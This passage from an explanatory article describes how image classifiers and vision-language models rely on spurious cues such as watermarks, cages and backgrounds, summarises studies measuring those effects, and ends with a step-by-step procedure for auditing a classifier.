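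When the researchers altered photos of other things so that the network would label them "Granny Smith", shapes that looked like text kept appearing. They suspected watermarks in the training set, where 90 of the 1,300 photos of Granny Smith apples had one, including 53 from the photo agency iStockphoto. To test this, they added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to test photos. The network had correctly labelled one photo as a bell pepper with 95% confidence, but with the watermark added, it labelled the photo "Granny Smith" with 65% confidence.

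They also tested two networks that had played no part in the search. Precision in this table is the share of photos labelled "Granny Smith" that really show one:

| Network | Accuracy for all labels | With the watermark | Granny Smith precision | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
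| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 86.6% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The watermark evidently affected the other networks as well, but the drop in precision involves fewer photos than its size suggests. The published percentages fit a test with 30 Granny Smith photos, in which the number of other photos that the ordinary ResNet50 wrongly labeled Granny Smith would have risen from 3 to 22. Most of its new mistakes involved other labels. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the lines in the watermark resemble bows, safety pins and reels.

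They found another shortcut when they tried to turn a photo of a coral reef into a shark. The program drew a shark when the target was "tiger shark", but a grid when it was "white shark". Many of the training photos of white sharks show parts of the photographer's protective cage. This method revealed the cue without any photo of a white shark, whereas a heat map could have highlighted a cage only in a photo that contained one.

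A person still had to recognise the grid as a cage and look through the training photos. The method also needs an adversarially trained network, so a developer with an ordinary classifier would be examining a different network from their own. The watermark test on ordinary networks is therefore essential evidence.

### Do current models still depend on backgrounds?

Most of these experiments are several years old, and networks have improved a good deal since. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find substantial background effects, though they differ on how much of the loss is due to shortcuts.

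The closest to the dog-versus-cat problem is by Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li cut 100 objects of each of eight kinds out of photos, scaled them to the same size and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. The classifiers had to choose among the eight kinds of object. This table shows how the average accuracy of 20 classifiers changed, in percentage points, compared with the same animals on plain grey:

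| Background | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | +0.3 | −23.9 |
| Sea | +0.4 | −23.7 |
| Snow | +0.4 | −20.3 |
| Trees | −0.1 | −14.1 |
| Building | −2.1 | −13.5 |
| Clouds | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| Sky | −0.4 | −6.2 |
| Concrete wall | −1.6 | −2.0 |

Cats were much harder to recognise outdoors, while dogs were hardly affected. The classifiers may still use the background when they recognise dogs. If grass counts as evidence for "dog", it can only make a dog easier to recognise, and the accuracy for dogs may already have been too high to rise much. The effect therefore appears in the results for cats, just as the effect of a colour shortcut appears in the results for light cats and dark dogs.

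Li also used half of the 40 classifiers to find the hardest assignment of one background to each kind of object, then tested that assignment on the other 20 classifiers with new photos. Average accuracy was 43.7%, down from 50.3% with random assignments. Most of the drop came from airplanes shown against buildings and trucks shown against the sea.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They defined two labels as related if classifiers use similar weights for them in their final layer. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the background became less related, by about 9 to 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower when the object was cut out and shown on a neutral background than in the original photo.

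The researchers also removed the object from photos, filled in the hole, and tested six of the models on the results. The models still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. The filled-in area may have preserved a hint of the object's outline, but the background probably explains much of the result. The models were still far more accurate with the object alone than with the background alone.

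Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have the same weakness. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 of them on UrbanCars, a set of composite photos in which both the background and a second object can suggest the wrong type of car. Two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) scored 86.4% and 31.2% in their worst groups on UrbanCars. When only model size changed, larger versions gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost an average of 4.2 points in the worst group on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose for 12 of the larger versions and fell for 13.

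The quality of the training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size.

Chatbots that answer questions about images can also go wrong when an object doesn't fit the scene. In one example from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse in an office but missed a train that was plainly visible there. The researchers took 50 questions about whether an object was present and kept the photos the same, but changed the object in each question to one for which the scene was misleading. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 100 to 61, when guessing would give about 50. It scored 79 on a larger set of 2,000 such questions. The new questions may also have been harder for other reasons. For example, in the larger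 set, the researchers chose the objects that were present from among the smaller ones in each photo.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 accidental patterns and found that even the best models often relied on such patterns. Training on artificial examples helped with new patterns but lowered overall performance. None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

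The main objection to such results is that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings each. One version of CLIP lost 23.8 points of accuracy on average, but the researchers attributed only 15.6% of its errors to the background. In 43.7% of the errors, the model had confused the object with something similar. When the researchers made the objects smaller, the share of errors they attributed to the background rose to 33.9%.

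Agarwal and colleagues' point is sound, but their percentages depend on a kind of heat map. They hid groups of similar patches from the model, mapped the effect and checked whether the map overlapped more with the object or the background. If a classifier scores two similar animals almost equally, the background may determine which one it picks, even when most of the map is on the animal. In another of their examples, the model mistook a chimpanzee for a siamang, a kind of gibbon, although the map was on the face. The map's location doesn't show which feature of the face caused the mistake or whether the trees contributed to it.

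### What can go wrong with an intervention

Editing an image can change more than the intended feature. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that three image encoders lost 5.95, 6.57 and 7.03 points when the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another photo of the same class. Since the new backgrounds should usually suggest the right label, some of the loss may come from the cutting and pasting. If a model loses 10 points with unrelated backgrounds and 7 with backgrounds from the same class, only the 3-point difference is good evidence that it relies on the type of background.

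Li used a stricter control, pasting each object back onto its own background. If this changed a classifier's number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800, Li left that classifier out of the main comparison. On the new photos, 6 of the 20 test classifiers failed this check. The check counts only the net change, so a classifier could still pass if the pasting made some correct answers wrong and equally many wrong answers correct.

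Hiding one cue at a time can also miss cues that the model uses. If either a dog's face or a watermark is enough for the label, hiding only one won't change the label, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. The auditor therefore has to hide both together as well. But a list of ten cues has 45 pairs and over a thousand combinations, so an auditor can't test them all and has to choose the most plausible ones.

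The same problem affects audits by group. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups, so two labels and ten cues give 2,048 groups. At 200 photos per group, the developer would need more than 400,000 photos, many of them showing rare combinations.

Finally, nobody can list every cue. Balanced results for light and dark fur don't rule out reliance on collars or camera settings. Testing on photos from a new source partly helps, because they may break accidental patterns that nobody has thought of. For example, testing on photos without watermarks exposed the shortcut in Google PAIR's Watermark Model. But the auditor still has to explain any drop in accuracy on the new photos, and if there is no drop, the new source may share the old one's shortcuts.

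### The order of an audit

Maps are cheap and can suggest cues, so they belong near the beginning. The later steps test those suggestions:

1. Check the map method on a model that is certain to use a known cue, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and preferably a cue similar to the suspected one.
2. Make maps for many photos, including mistakes, and explain the difference between the "dog" and "cat" logits. List everything in the highlighted areas that could predict the label. If the maps fall on the face, that includes fur colour, texture and collars as well as shape.
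3. Add cues that the maps may miss, such as backgrounds, missing objects and image quality. Training photos and generated counterfactuals are good places to look for them.
4. Sort new test photos into groups for each suspected cue and compare the model's answers. A large effect, like the 60 points for fur colour, is a good reason to look at that cue more closely.
5. Edit the cue in individual photos, both adding and removing it, and make a control edit of the same size. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues measures the effect of adding a cue. Record the change in the logit difference as well as the label, because a cue can have an effect without reversing the decision.
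6. Change the most plausible cues together, in case one stands in for another.
7. Test the model on photos from a source that played no part in the earlier steps, and repeat the audit whenever the model is retrained.
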